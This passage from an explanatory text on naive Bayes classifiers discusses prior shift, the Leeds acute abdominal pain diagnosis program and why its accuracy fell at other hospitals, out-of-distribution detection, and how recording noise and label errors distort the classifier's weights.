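In another method, the clinic averages the stated probabilities over the new patients, takes the average as the new prior, recalculates every probability and repeats until the prior stops changing. This is a form of the expectation–maximisation algorithm. Starting from 87%, the prior falls to 58.3%, then 51.1%, then 50.1%. The method needs reasonably accurate initial probabilities, so double-counted evidence can bias the result.

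Both methods assume that the features have the same distribution within each class as they did in training. Suppose 87% of the clinic's patients are pregnant, as in training, but a worn scanner now misses half of all pregnancies. The classifier outputs "pregnant" for only 64% of patients, and the formula gives a π of 67%. With that prior, the output for two positive tests and a negative scan changes to "not pregnant", although the true probability of pregnancy with this scanner is 0.993. Adjusting the prior lowers the detection rate from 73% to 50%.

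The clinic could have detected this without labels. About 20% of its patients would have positive urine and blood tests and a negative scan, but under the learned probabilities that pattern can't exceed 4.7%, whatever the share of pregnancies. It is therefore worth comparing how often whole patterns occur with how often the corrected model predicts them. Even if the frequencies match, only labelled cases can rule out changes in the tests that produce the same frequencies as a change in the prior.

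### The Leeds abdominal pain program

When a classifier moves to a new site, several kinds of shift usually occur together. One of the best-documented examples is a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that doctors and computer scientists in Leeds, England, developed around 1970. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) and *Data Mining and Model Simplicity* (Provan and Singh, 1996) both describe its method as naive Bayes. A doctor recorded 36 items, such as the patient's age, the location of the pain and any tenderness. The program then gave probabilities for seven diagnoses, including appendicitis and "non-specific abdominal pain", used mainly for pain with no apparent cause.

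The Leeds team tested the program in 1971 on 304 patients in one surgical unit. The program's most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each patient. If anything, the comparison favored the clinicians. The program used the findings from a registrar's first examination, while senior clinicians often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The team also counted as errors eight patients with conditions outside the program's list and two for whom the doctors couldn't agree on the findings.

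Later tests of the same system were much less consistent. The table gives the system's results for appendicitis in five of the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed.

| Country and year of publication | Patients | Share with appendicitis | Appendicitis cases detected | Other patients correctly classed as not having appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England (Leeds), 1972 | 304 | 28% | 84 of 85 (99%) | 96% |
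| Canada, 1976 | 104 | 33% | 31 of 34 (91%) | 99% |
| Norway, 1987 | 77 | 23% | 13 of 18 (72%) | 53% |
| UK, 1992 | 1,985 | 7% | 82 of 130 (63%) | 95% |
| Germany, 1993 | 1,254 | 17% | 111 of 210 (53%) | 90% |

The program seems to have continued to work well when it was moved to Canada, although its own developers ran that study. The other three evaluations were independent. The Norwegian one was very small, so the program's detection rate there could plausibly have been anywhere from 49% to 88%.

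Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tried the program in eight British hospitals, two of them in Leeds. By then its probabilities came from 6,000 patients in 13 countries. It was right in 68.2% of 5,739 cases, or just over 70% when cases that doctors had considered too obvious to enter were included. The larger and more varied database hadn't restored the original accuracy. Probabilities pooled from many hospitals are averages and may not fit any one hospital.

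The worst results came from three Scottish hospitals. *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989) reports that, in 6,962 cases, a program called CAD-A was 48–59% accurate and an amended version 56–62%, compared with 65% for clinicians. It concludes that programs based on Bayes' formula have no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. CAD-A is probably the program that Liu and colleagues list as CADA, separately from the Leeds program, though people sometimes quote these figures as a test of the Leeds program. If so, the Scottish study is evidence about the same kind of classifier but doesn't show how the Leeds program performed elsewhere.

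The study's conclusion also seems too strong. Liu and colleagues pooled the four comparisons with unaided doctors that they considered least biased, and found no clear difference between programs and doctors in missed appendicitis or false alarms. All four comparisons tested Bayesian programs away from the site where they were developed.

### Why the accuracy fell

Different frequencies of the listed diseases can't explain the drop from 91.8% to 68.2%. In the 1971 trial, the program was right for at least 91% of the patients with each listed diagnosis except pancreatitis, where it was right for 6 of 8. Unless pancreatitis was far more common, no mix of the seven diseases could have brought the program's accuracy much below 91%. Conditions outside the list could have, but only if they made up about a quarter of all patients, compared with under 3% in Leeds. Anyone with the original results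 and a new hospital's disease frequencies can do this calculation before installing the program.

Prior shift alone also can't explain why the program's detection of appendicitis fell from 99% to 63% or 53%. If the program stays the same, prior shift doesn't change the share of appendicitis cases it detects, because patients with appendicitis have the same findings as before. So either the recorded findings of appendicitis patients were different, someone had changed the program's probabilities, or the researchers used a different standard for the final diagnosis. A lower prior in the program may be part of the explanation. Lowering the prior for appendicitis from 28% to 6% subtracts 1.8 from its log-odds, which would make the program miss more cases.

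The patients themselves probably differed in ways that the diagnosis doesn't capture. In the 1971 trial, a doctor had already admitted them to a surgical unit. Emergency departments see people earlier, and someone in the first hours of appendicitis may not yet have the typical signs. The setting mattered even within Leeds. When Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) studied 1,537 supposed cases of acute abdominal pain in the same hospital's emergency department, 341 had had pain for more than a week, pain incidental to some other condition, or no pain at all. The researchers excluded these patients, but a program in routine use would have to deal with them.

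Doctors also record findings differently. The Leeds team had anticipated this and, according to Hasman in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, checked whether doctors interpreted each item the same way, dropped the items where they differed and defined the rest precisely. When the program moved to other sites, doctors there still understood the terms differently, which Hasman says could make the program dangerous to use. It performed well there only after much extra work, including training the doctors.

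Suppose doctors at the original hospital record tenderness in 80% of appendicitis patients and 20% of others, so that a "no" has a weight of −1.39. Doctors at a new hospital record it only when it is severe, in 50% of appendicitis patients and 5% of others. A "no" should now have a weight of −0.64, so the program subtracts too much from the log-odds of the half of appendicitis patients who have a "no" recorded. Small errors also add up. If each of 36 weights were off by 0.1 in the same direction, the log-odds would move by 3.6, enough to lower a probability from 97% to 50%.

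The list of diagnoses and the standard for the final diagnosis also affect accuracy. Provan and Singh tested naive Bayes on 1,270 patients with abdominal pain of gynaecological origin, using 19 possible diagnoses. It was right in 60.6% of all the cases tested, but in 67.8% when they used only cases with a definite diagnosis. Two hospitals could therefore report different accuracies for the same program if only one of them counts doubtful cases.

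The independence assumption is a less likely cause. Provan and Singh also tried a classifier that models dependence between features, and it did slightly worse than naive Bayes, at 57.2%. The program also made the same assumption in Leeds, where it did very well.

The design of the studies probably explains some of the decline. Liu and colleagues compared 30 tests of various decision tools for abdominal pain using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times as high when researchers tested a tool where it was developed as when they tested it elsewhere (95% confidence interval 3 to 22). It was three times as high when developers tested their own tool as when others did, and it fell by about 12% with each later year of publication. These effects overlap, because developers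 often ran the early tests at the original site, and Liu and colleagues examined only one factor at a time. Some of the eightfold difference may therefore reflect developers' optimism rather than a real loss of accuracy.

No study separated these explanations. Differences in patients and recording seem the most important, because both change the weights, and wrong weights would explain the missed appendicitis. But the initial figure of 91.8% probably also overstated the classifier's accuracy.

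### The program's accuracy and its effect on doctors

In the best-known result of the eight-hospital trial, the first doctor to see each patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the hospitals introduced the program and 65.3% afterwards, and the number of unnecessary operations fell by almost half. This is impressive, especially since the program itself was right only 68.2% of the time. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the program came with structured forms and, for some doctors, feedback on their performance, so the improvement may not be due to the program alone.

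Part of the improvement came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients without one fell from 14% to 2%. Among patients with a recorded diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 53% to 67%, so the drop in missing diagnoses accounts for nearly a third of the overall gain. In the four hospitals that compared different combinations, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with forms alone and to 64.8% with forms and the program.

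Liu and colleagues found only one randomised trial of the program's effect on doctors. It had four groups: no aid, forms, forms plus the program, and forms plus the program and monthly feedback. Doctors without any aid admitted 42.8% of patients to hospital, compared with 34.2–38.5% in the other groups. But the unaided group appears to be a baseline period from before the program arrived. It had 1,610 patients and 689 admissions, and Adams and colleagues report 1,611 patients and 689 admissions at Whipps Cross Hospital in London for that period. The other three groups total 3,583 patients and 1,332 admissions, exactly the hospital's totals for the period afterwards. If the unaided group is the baseline period, comparisons with it are not randomised, and the two publications are not independent evidence.

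The groups that used forms can still be compared with one another. Doctors admitted 38.2% of patients with forms alone and 38.5% with forms and the program. They recognised 42% of 92 appendicitis cases with forms alone and 48% of 73 with both, but these samples are so small that chance could easily explain the difference. The program may have had little effect partly because doctors in the program group had its answer before making their diagnosis in only 39% of eligible cases. In the two groups with access to the program, it detected 82 of 130 appendicitis cases, compared with 61 in the doctors' initial diagnoses.

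Doctors in Leeds had also improved during the original trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks report that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then moved back towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. The researchers had withheld the program's answers from the doctors treating the 304 patients, so at least some of the benefit must have had another source. De Dombal and colleagues suggest that it came from constant feedback and the discipline of recording findings for a computer. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) reviewed fifteen years of such work and recommended concentrating on forms and feedback instead of the computer.

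A decision aid can also make doctors' diagnoses worse. Liu and colleagues also reviewed a before-and-after study of a different diagnostic score, in which the share of patients without appendicitis whom doctors classified correctly fell from 86.4% to 78.1%.

### What to measure at a new site

A hospital that wants to use such a program should first run it on every eligible patient in the department that will use it, without showing the output to anyone, including the people who decide the final diagnosis. This gives the hospital its own class frequencies, including the share of patients with conditions outside the program's list, and its own error rate for each diagnosis. The hospital should also check the program's stated probabilities against the outcomes.

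The team can use the same cases to check whether the weights are still accurate. For each finding, it compares the frequency among local patients with a given diagnosis to the frequency the program learned. A difference may come from the patients or from how staff record findings. To help tell which, two staff members can examine the same patients and record their findings independently, which is particularly useful if one of them has worked at the original site. Training staff can fix inconsistent recording, but if the patients are different, the program needs new weights.

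The rarest important class determines how many patients the test needs. With 100 appendicitis cases and a detection rate of 95%, the standard error of that rate is about two percentage points. A surgical unit like the one in Leeds, where 28% of patients had appendicitis, would need about 360 patients to find 100 cases. An emergency department where 6% have it would need about 1,700. Total sample size can be misleading because a test on 300 patients in that department would include only about 18 appendicitis cases.

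If only the class frequencies differ, correcting the prior is enough. Otherwise the hospital should relearn the weights from local cases, then test the new version on fresh ones. CLRC, a machine-learning group at Royal Holloway, University of London, worked with an Edinburgh hospital on data from 6,387 patients with abdominal pain. A simple Bayes classifier was right 74% of the time, compared with 76% for consultants and 65% for registrars. That is far below the original Leeds figure, but respectable for nine possible diseases.

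A small hospital may not have enough cases to re-estimate every weight. It can instead treat each old probability as if it came from a modest number of extra patients. For example, if the old rate for a finding is 90% and counts as 20 patients, 18 of those patients are assumed to have the finding. If 18 of 30 local patients also have it, the new estimate is (18 + 18) / 50 = 72%. Using fewer findings also helps, since it leaves fewer definitions to teach and fewer weights to check. Crichton, Fryer and Spicer (1987), in *Some points on the use of ‘independent Bayes’*, report that restricting the number of findings reduced dependence between them without making the program less effective. In Provan and Singh's data, about 16 of the 169 features gave an accuracy of 58.9%, less than two percentage points below the full set.

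The silent run can't show whether the program helps its users. To find out, the hospital needs to compare doctors using the forms alone with doctors using both the forms and the program during the same months, and record how often the output arrived before the decision. If doctors do as well with the forms alone, the hospital can have most of the benefit without relying on the classifier.

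## Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Relearning the weights at a new site helps only with the kinds of input in that site's records. An out-of-distribution input belongs to a kind that the training distribution rarely or never produces. Naive Bayes usually still gives it a category and a probability, and how it arrives at them depends on what is unusual about the input.

| Unusual input | Example | What naive Bayes does |
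|---|---|---|
| A value never seen in training | A new word in a message | Uses a weight set by smoothing, or ignores the value |
| Familiar values in a new combination | A four-year-old who weighs 90 kg | Adds up the usual weights |
| A number far outside the training range | A temperature entered in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius | Extends the fitted curves to that number |
| A class that the model doesn't have | A patient with an eighth disease, when the program knows seven | Chooses one of the classes it has |

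### Values never seen in training

Without smoothing, a value that never occurred in training has a probability of zero in every class. The probability of the whole input, p(f), is then also zero, and each class's probability is zero divided by zero. The definition Detavernier and De Bock use leaves every class as a possible prediction, but real software might return the first class on its list.

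Smoothing gives a value absent from the training data a weight, but the weight can be arbitrary. Suppose a mail filter learned from 20,000 words of spam and 80,000 words of legitimate mail, with α = 1 and a 10,000-word vocabulary taken from a dictionary. A dictionary word that occurred in neither class gets a probability of 1/30,000 in spam and 1/90,000 in legitimate mail. Its weight of evidence for spam is log 3, or 1.10, only because the filter had less spam to learn from. Five such words would raise the probability of spam from 50% to 99.6%.

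Smoothing also affects words that occurred in only one class. For a word that occurred once in the legitimate mail and never in the spam, the weight depends heavily on α:

| α | Weight of evidence for spam |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.41 |
| 0.1 | −1.05 |
| 0.01 | −3.23 |

With α = 1, the filter treats a word it has seen only in legitimate mail as a sign of spam. With α = 0.01, it treats the same word as strong evidence against spam. Neither result is reasonable. If the word were equally common in both classes, it would occur only 0.25 times on average in 20,000 words of spam, so its absence there is only weak evidence against spam. *Naive Bayes for text classification with unbalanced classes* (2006) proposes a correction to the multinomial classifier for training data with some classes much larger than others.

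Detavernier and De Bock chose the amount of smoothing by cross-validation in their experiments on public data sets. Cross-validation is sensible for ordinary inputs, but its held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases, so it can't measure how the classifier will handle text from other sources. A University of Illinois lecture calls current smoothing methods "witchcraft" because they work well in practice but have a weak theoretical basis.

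Another option is to delete unknown words before classifying, as lecture slides from USTH, a university in Vietnam, recommend. This removes the arbitrary weight, but the multinomial classifier then relies on whatever words remain, and returns the prior if none do. Suppose an English mail filter receives a message in German, and the only word in its vocabulary is "die", a German word for "the". If the word has a weight of 0.8 for spam and occurs six times, it raises the probability of spam from a prior of 20% to 97%. The Bernoulli variant also counts absent words as evidence, which is a problem here because almost every English word is absent.

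The program should count the unknown words before it deletes them. A message in which 95% of the words are unknown is clearly unfamiliar, but nobody can tell that from the remaining words.

### Numbers far outside the training range

Gaussian naive Bayes can be extremely confident about numbers unlike any it has seen. Suppose classes A and B are equally common. A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The log-odds of A at a value x are

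log 2 − x²/2 + (x − 3)²/8

| Value | Standard deviations from A's mean | Standard deviations from B's mean | Log-odds of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.8 | A |
| −3 | 3 | 3 | +0.7 | A |
| −5 | 5 | 4 | −3.8 | B |
| −10 | 10 | 6.5 | −28.2 | B |

A value of −10 is closer to A's mean than to B's, but the model assigns it to B by about 28 units of log-odds, or odds of more than a trillion to one, because B's curve is wider and falls more slowly. B still fits very badly, since only about one case of B in 25 billion would be this low. The log-odds measure only how much worse A fits. The model assigns values between −3.42 and 1.42 to A and all others to B.

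Giving both classes the same width wouldn't solve the problem. If both standard deviations were 1, the log-odds at −10 would be 34.5 in favor of A. A may look like a more natural choice, but such high confidence would be no better justified.

Unit errors can produce even larger numbers. In the earlier example of detecting infection from body temperature, if a nurse enters a healthy temperature as 98.6, in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the error adds about 18,000 to the log-odds of infection, and no realistic combination of other findings could outweigh it. A simple range check would catch this mistake. Engineers can also cap the weight of each feature so that one bad number can't decide the answer.

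### Classes that the model does not have

Naive Bayes gives its classes probabilities that add up to one, even when none of the classes is right. Suppose a program chooses among seven equally common diagnoses, and a patient has a disease that isn't one of them. The patient's findings have a probability of 10⁻⁹ under appendicitis and 10⁻¹² under each of the other six diagnoses. The program then gives appendicitis a probability of 99.4%.

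If a typical appendicitis patient's findings have a probability of about 10⁻⁵ and a new patient's findings have a probability of about 10⁻⁹, the new patient's findings are 10,000 times less probable than usual. Bayes' rule divides by p(f), the overall probability of the findings, so the classifier's answer doesn't show how unusual they are. Adding an "other" class can help, but the classifier learns to recognise only the kinds of "other" in its training data.

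### Three ways to detect unfamiliar inputs

An engineer can recover the lost information by calculating p(f) itself:

p(f) = Σ p(c) · p(f₁ | c) · … · p(fₙ | c)

where the sum is over the classes. The system flags any input whose p(f) is below a threshold, which the engineer can set so that it flags, say, the least probable 5% of ordinary inputs. In the Gaussian example, such a threshold flags values below about −2 or above about 6, so it easily catches −10.

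The highest class probability is simpler to use, because the classifier already produces it. The system flags an input if even its most probable class has a low probability. This works badly in the Gaussian example, where −10 gets a class probability of almost exactly 1 and passes. The system would instead flag values around 1.42, which are common in training but could easily belong to either class.

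A separate detector learns what ordinary inputs look like without using the classifier. The k-nearest-neighbours method, for example, flags an input if it is far from the most similar training cases. Such a detector can account for dependence between features, which naive Bayes ignores, but it is a second model that the team has to test and maintain. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja, 2026) describes a model that reduces some of that work. It is trained once on artificial data, then estimates how common each row of a new table is without further training or tuning.

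### Measuring how well a detector works

A detector gives each input a novelty score, and a good one gives unfamiliar inputs higher scores. Suppose five familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four unfamiliar ones score 4, 6, 7 and 9. There are 20 ways to pair a familiar input with an unfamiliar one, and the unfamiliar one scores higher in 16 of them. The detector therefore has an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 80%. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and one below 50% means that unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than familiar ones.

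AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. Researchers therefore also report the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, usually 95%. In the small example, a threshold of 6 catches three of the four unfamiliar inputs and produces one false alarm among the five familiar ones. Catching the fourth requires a threshold of 4, which raises the false-alarm rate from 20% to 40%.

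Because researchers define this second measure in two ways, a team should check the definition before comparing published figures. *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020) counts familiar inputs as the positive class, so its "false positive rate at 95%" is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 95 of them and raises 990 false alarms, so reviewers have to check more than ten ordinary inputs for every unfamiliar one it catches.

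### Document length and dependent features distort p(f)

Every extra word multiplies p(f) by another small number. If a typical word has a probability of about 1 in 1,100, each one lowers log p(f) by about 7. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) uses text data in which news headlines average 10 words and one set of film reviews averages 231. The typical headline would have a log p(f) of about −70 and the typical review about −1,600. A threshold set on headlines would flag nearly every review because of its length alone. It would also accept five words of near-gibberish with a log probability of −12 each, because their total is only −60.

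Dividing log p(f) by the number of words removes most of this effect, but averages over short texts vary more. Suppose the words' log-probabilities are independent, with a mean of −7 and a standard deviation of 2. An average of −7.5 is then only 0.8 standard deviations below the mean for a 10-word text, which is unremarkable. For a 200-word text it is 3.5 standard deviations below, which is very suspicious. Comparing each text with training texts of similar length is therefore better.

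Dependent features can make ordinary inputs look rare. If ten fields on a form all record the same answer, and one patient in ten gives it, naive Bayes calculates a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 0.1. A check that flags low-probability inputs would constantly flag these patients.

Dependence between features can also make a strange input look ordinary to naive Bayes. Suppose two thermometers measure the same thing, and their readings have a correlation of 0.95 within a class. If one reading is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the other is 1.5 below, one thermometer has probably failed. Under a joint normal distribution, this disagreement is about 10¹⁹ times less probable than both readings being 1.5 standard deviations above average. Naive Bayes ignores the correlation, so it gives both cases the same probability within that class.

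*Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (Islam, 2025) demonstrates this problem with HBOS, a detector that multiplies densities from a separate histogram for each feature. In one artificial data set, normal points lie along a line, and HBOS gives low novelty scores to two outliers that are far from the line but have ordinary values on each axis. Naive Bayes would miss them too if all the normal points belonged to one class. In another data set, the normal points form two clusters. HBOS again misses the outliers, but naive Bayes could catch them if each cluster were a class, because it learns separate distributions for each class.

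Adding a histogram for every pair of features helps only sometimes. Across 17 public data sets, it raised the AUROC of Islam's method on 10 and lowered it on 6. On a data set of vowels, AUROC rose from 68% to 74%, but on one of handwritten digits it fell from 83% to 63%.

*ADBench* (2022), a comparison of 30 detection methods, tested this kind of input more directly, with generated cases that kept each feature's usual distribution but removed the dependence between features. Among the methods that learn without labelled anomalies, kNN was the best at finding these cases. If impossible combinations are the main concern, a distance-based detector is therefore a better choice than p(f).

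### Experiments on tables and text

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, tested detectors on records of intensive-care patients. In one experiment, they multiplied one feature of ordinary records by 10, 100 or 1,000, as a mistake in units might. They repeated this with 100 choices of feature and five training runs. The table compares the highest class probability of a simple neural network with the local outlier factor, a separate detector that checks whether an input is in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours.

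| Feature multiplied by | AUROC, highest class probability | AUROC, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.5% | 84.4% |
| 100 | 27.1% | 89.4% |
| 1,000 | 14.2% | 90.5% |

The network grew more confident as the numbers became more extreme, much as the Gaussian classifier did at −10. This is strong evidence against relying on class probabilities to catch extreme numbers, although a different type of network, a transformer, did better at the largest factor.

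Baran and colleagues trained a language model to sort headlines into seven news categories, then tested eight detectors on other material. They repeated the training five times.

| Unfamiliar text | AUROC, highest class probability | AUROC, kNN |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines from ten other categories | 74.2% | 80.1% |
| Tweets | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| Long film reviews | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Languages other than English | 95.1% | 99.6% |
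| Headlines made of random words from a known category | 59.0% | 67.6% |

All the methods had trouble with the random headlines, which any reader would recognise as nonsense. Naive Bayes would probably do worse, because a multinomial classifier assumes each word in a headline is drawn at random from the category's words, which is almost exactly how the researchers made these headlines. Using its p(f) to tell them from real headlines should therefore be close to guessing.

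Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested detectors in a harder situation, where even the familiar classes come from new sources. They used 14 tables and left one class out of each. All the test rows came from later periods or from new entities, such as people or courses absent from the training data. Most of the detectors used TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts from a table of labelled examples, or worked directly on the features.

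| Detector | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC on any table | False positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 56.6% | 13.1% | 68.1% |
| ECOD (examines each feature separately) | 63.1% | 40.2% | 72.1% |
| kNN | 74.2% | 48.5% | 59.1% |
| CCD (the new method) | 81.8% | 48.8% | 50.3% |

Even the best detector had a false positive rate of about 50%. It either flagged about half of the ordinary inputs or missed about half of the unfamiliar ones, depending on how "false positive" is defined. On at least one table, all of these detectors did worse than chance.

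Detectors often rated known classes from new entities as more unusual than the class left out of training. On a data set of gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar entities, 0.51 for known classes from new entities, and 0.76 for the class absent from training. A hospital that set its threshold on its own patients could therefore reject many ordinary patients from elsewhere. On six of the tables, testing on familiar entities instead of new ones raised AUROC by 5 to 16 percentage points, so the usual random split, which tests on familiar entities, overstates detectors' performance.

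CCD deals with this by leaving one group of entities out of the training data, scoring its rows against the rest, and repeating the process for other groups. The results show how unusual a known class looks when it comes from a new source. The same method would be easy to use with naive Bayes because training consists of counting. An engineer can subtract one hospital's counts, calculate p(f) for its patients, repeat these steps for each hospital, and set the threshold from all the results.

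None of these three studies tested naive Bayes's own p(f). ECOD is probably the closest comparison, but it ignores the classes. A team that wants to use p(f) should compare it with kNN on its own data before choosing.

### Unfamiliar patients with ordinary results

Suppose a patient who isn't pregnant comes to the clinic with a condition that raises the hormones the urine and blood tests detect. Both tests are positive and the scan is negative. The three-test classifier gives her a 96.5% probability of pregnancy and outputs "pregnant".

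Her results are common. About 4.2% of the clinic's patients have the same pattern, and two other patterns are rarer. A threshold on p(f) that flagged her would also flag every other patient with one of these three patterns, or about 10% of all patients. A kNN detector would find many training patients with exactly the same results, and a more advanced detector couldn't distinguish her from them either, because nothing in the three results sets her apart.

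The intensive-care data contain a milder version of this problem. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained models on patients over 70 and tried to detect younger ones. In one of the two databases, every detector had an AUROC between 44% and 52%. The age groups were different populations, but their recorded measurements overlapped too much for the detectors to separate them.

The clinic therefore has to find this limit from medical knowledge. Suppose it allows at most 1% of "pregnant" answers to be wrong, and both hormone tests are always positive in people with the condition. With the classifier's usual error rates, the limit is about 0.55% of the clinic's patients, or one in 180, having the condition. A general clinic might be well below this, while one that takes referrals from a specialist unit might be far above it.

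At that limit, about 50 extra patients in every 10,000 would have two positive tests and a negative scan. A clinic that tracked how often each pattern occurred might notice the increase, but it wouldn't know which patients were responsible. To identify them, it would need information the classifier doesn't have, such as the patient's medical history or a test for the other condition. Someone who knows which conditions raise these hormones has to tell the designers to collect that information.

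## Noisy, missing and cluttered data

A classifier can misclassify even a familiar kind of patient if the record is poor. Noise is incorrect content, such as a positive scan recorded as negative. Missing data is content the record lacks, such as the result of a scan that nobody performed. Clutter is correct content that doesn't help to identify the class, such as the legal notice at the bottom of an email. Text that repeats itself or covers several classes is also clutter.

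### Recording errors shrink the weights

Suppose a feature value has probability a in the class and b outside it, and staff enter the opposite value at random in a share e of cases. The recorded value then has the probabilities

a′ = a + e(1 − 2a) and b′ = b + e(1 − 2b)

Subtracting gives a′ − b′ = (1 − 2e)(a − b). The gap narrows as e grows and disappears at e = ½, when the record is no better than a coin toss. The weight of evidence becomes log(a′ / b′), which falls fastest when b is small. For example, if a scan is positive for 90% of pregnant patients and 1% of others, and staff misrecord 1% of results, the share of non-pregnant patients with a recorded positive rises from 1% to almost 2%.

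| Scan results with recording errors | Weight of a recorded positive | Weight of a recorded negative | True probability of pregnancy, positive scan and two negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4.50 | −2.29 | 0.987 |
| 1% | +3.81 | −2.21 | 0.973 |
| 5% | +2.68 | −1.91 | 0.922 |
| 6.8% | +2.40 | −1.79 | 0.900 |
| 10% | +2.03 | −1.60 | 0.861 |
| 20% | +1.28 | −1.12 | 0.745 |

A classifier trained on correct records outputs a probability of 0.987 in every row. Once staff misrecord more than about 6.8% of scans, the true probability of pregnancy after a positive scan and two negative tests falls below the 0.9 threshold. At that point 1.4% of all "pregnant" answers are wrong, up from 0.3%. The requirement to catch 90% of pregnancies allows a higher misrecording rate, about 11%.

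The limit for one feature also depends on errors in the others. If staff misrecord all three tests at the same rate, the limit for this pattern rises from 6.8% to about 10.7%, because the errors also weaken the evidence from the two negative results.

A clinic can estimate the error rate e, without knowing which records are wrong, from how often two people disagree when recording the same scans. If their errors are independent, they disagree in a fraction 2e(1 − e) of cases. For example, an error rate of 6.8% would produce disagreement in about 13% of cases.

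Random errors of this kind are harmless to some classifiers. *Attribute noise robust binary classification* (2019) proves that, under one model of symmetric noise below 50%, the noise only scales down a linear classifier fitted by least squares, so its decisions stay the same. In naive Bayes, however, the weights shrink unevenly. Errors in 10% of results remove 55% of a positive scan's weight but only 32% of a positive urine test's, so their relative weights change.

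Noise has a similar effect on continuous measurements. If a feature has the same standard deviation σ in both classes and the instrument adds random error with standard deviation τ, the feature's correct weight is its noise-free weight multiplied by σ² / (σ² + τ²). If the error is as large as the natural variation (τ = σ), the weight is halved.

### Noise in training and noise in use

If the training records contain the same errors as the records the classifier will see in use, counting automatically gives the error-prone features smaller weights. Cleaning only the training data can therefore make the classifier less accurate.

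In *A study of the effect of different types of noise*, Nettleton, Orriols-Puig and Fornells (2010) used 13 two-class data sets. They replaced 10% or 50% of each feature's values with random numbers from that feature's range. In separate runs, they changed class labels in the training data. The table gives average accuracy for naive Bayes, the decision-tree method C4.5, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the widest gap between the classes.

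| Noise | Naive Bayes | C4.5 | Nearest neighbour | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 89.3% | 90.8% | 87.2% |
| 10% of test values | 87.7% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 85.8% |
| 50% of training values | 88.1% | 86.3% | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| 50% of test values | 73.7% | 73.7% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| 50% of training and test values | 77.1% | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| 10% label noise in training | 86.9% | 89.1% | 86.2% | 86.6% |
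| 50% label noise in training | 68.2% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 39.4% |

Heavy noise in the training values lowered naive Bayes's performance by only two percentage points, while the same noise in the test values lowered it by 16. When the test values were noisy, training on equally noisy values recovered about three of those points. Nettleton and colleagues conclude that training noise causes the most difficulty, but their own figures for feature values suggest the opposite. A team that has cleaned its training data still needs to know how noisy the data will be after deployment.

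The study is also the usual evidence that naive Bayes tolerates noise well. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014), for example, cites it as showing that naive Bayes has the best noise tolerance, which slightly overstates the result. Naive Bayes had the best average rank, but the methods differed significantly (at the 10% level) in only five of the eleven noise conditions, and the 13 data sets came from only seven problems. When Nettleton and colleagues gave both classes equal importance, nearest neighbour had a slightly higher average score than naive Bayes (69.9% against 68.3%).

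### When wrong labels change the decision

Suppose the people who label the training data pick the wrong one of two classes in a share ρ of cases, regardless of the features. If P is the true probability of a class for some input, the share of such inputs that carry its label is

P′ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)P

As long as ρ is below ½, P′ is above ½ exactly when P is. A classifier that learned P′ perfectly would therefore make the same decisions as one that learned P at a threshold of ½, but not at 0.9. With 5% label errors, P has to reach 0.944 before P′ reaches 0.9, and with 10% it has to reach 1. A team that knows ρ can correct for this by lowering the threshold, to 0.86 when 5% of labels are wrong.

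Wrong labels cause a further problem for naive Bayes because it learns each feature's frequency within each labelled group rather than learning P′ directly, and the errors mix the groups. Suppose 870 of 1,000 training patients are pregnant and 1.3% of the labels in each class are wrong. About 11 pregnant patients then end up among the 139 labelled "not pregnant". Most of the 11 have positive scans, so the scan's apparent false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 8%. If the error rate is any higher, the classifier's estimated probability of pregnancy for a patient with a positive scan and two negative tests falls below the threshold of 0.9, although the true probability is still 0.987.

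With 10% label errors, the classifier outputs "pregnant" only if the urine test and the scan are both positive, and it detects 66% of pregnancies instead of 95%. Even at a threshold of one half, two of the eight decisions change. More training data wouldn't help. Label errors affect the rarer class most, because even a small mislabeled share of the common class is large compared with the rare class. If the team measures the error rate by rechecking a sample of labels, it can correct the counts before calculating the weights.

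Errors that affect one class more than the other can do even more damage. In the label-noise runs, Nettleton and colleagues changed labels only in the majority class. At "50% noise", half of the majority-class cases had the minority label, so a classifier that learned the labels perfectly would never give the majority class a probability above one half. This explains how the SVM could score only 39.4%.

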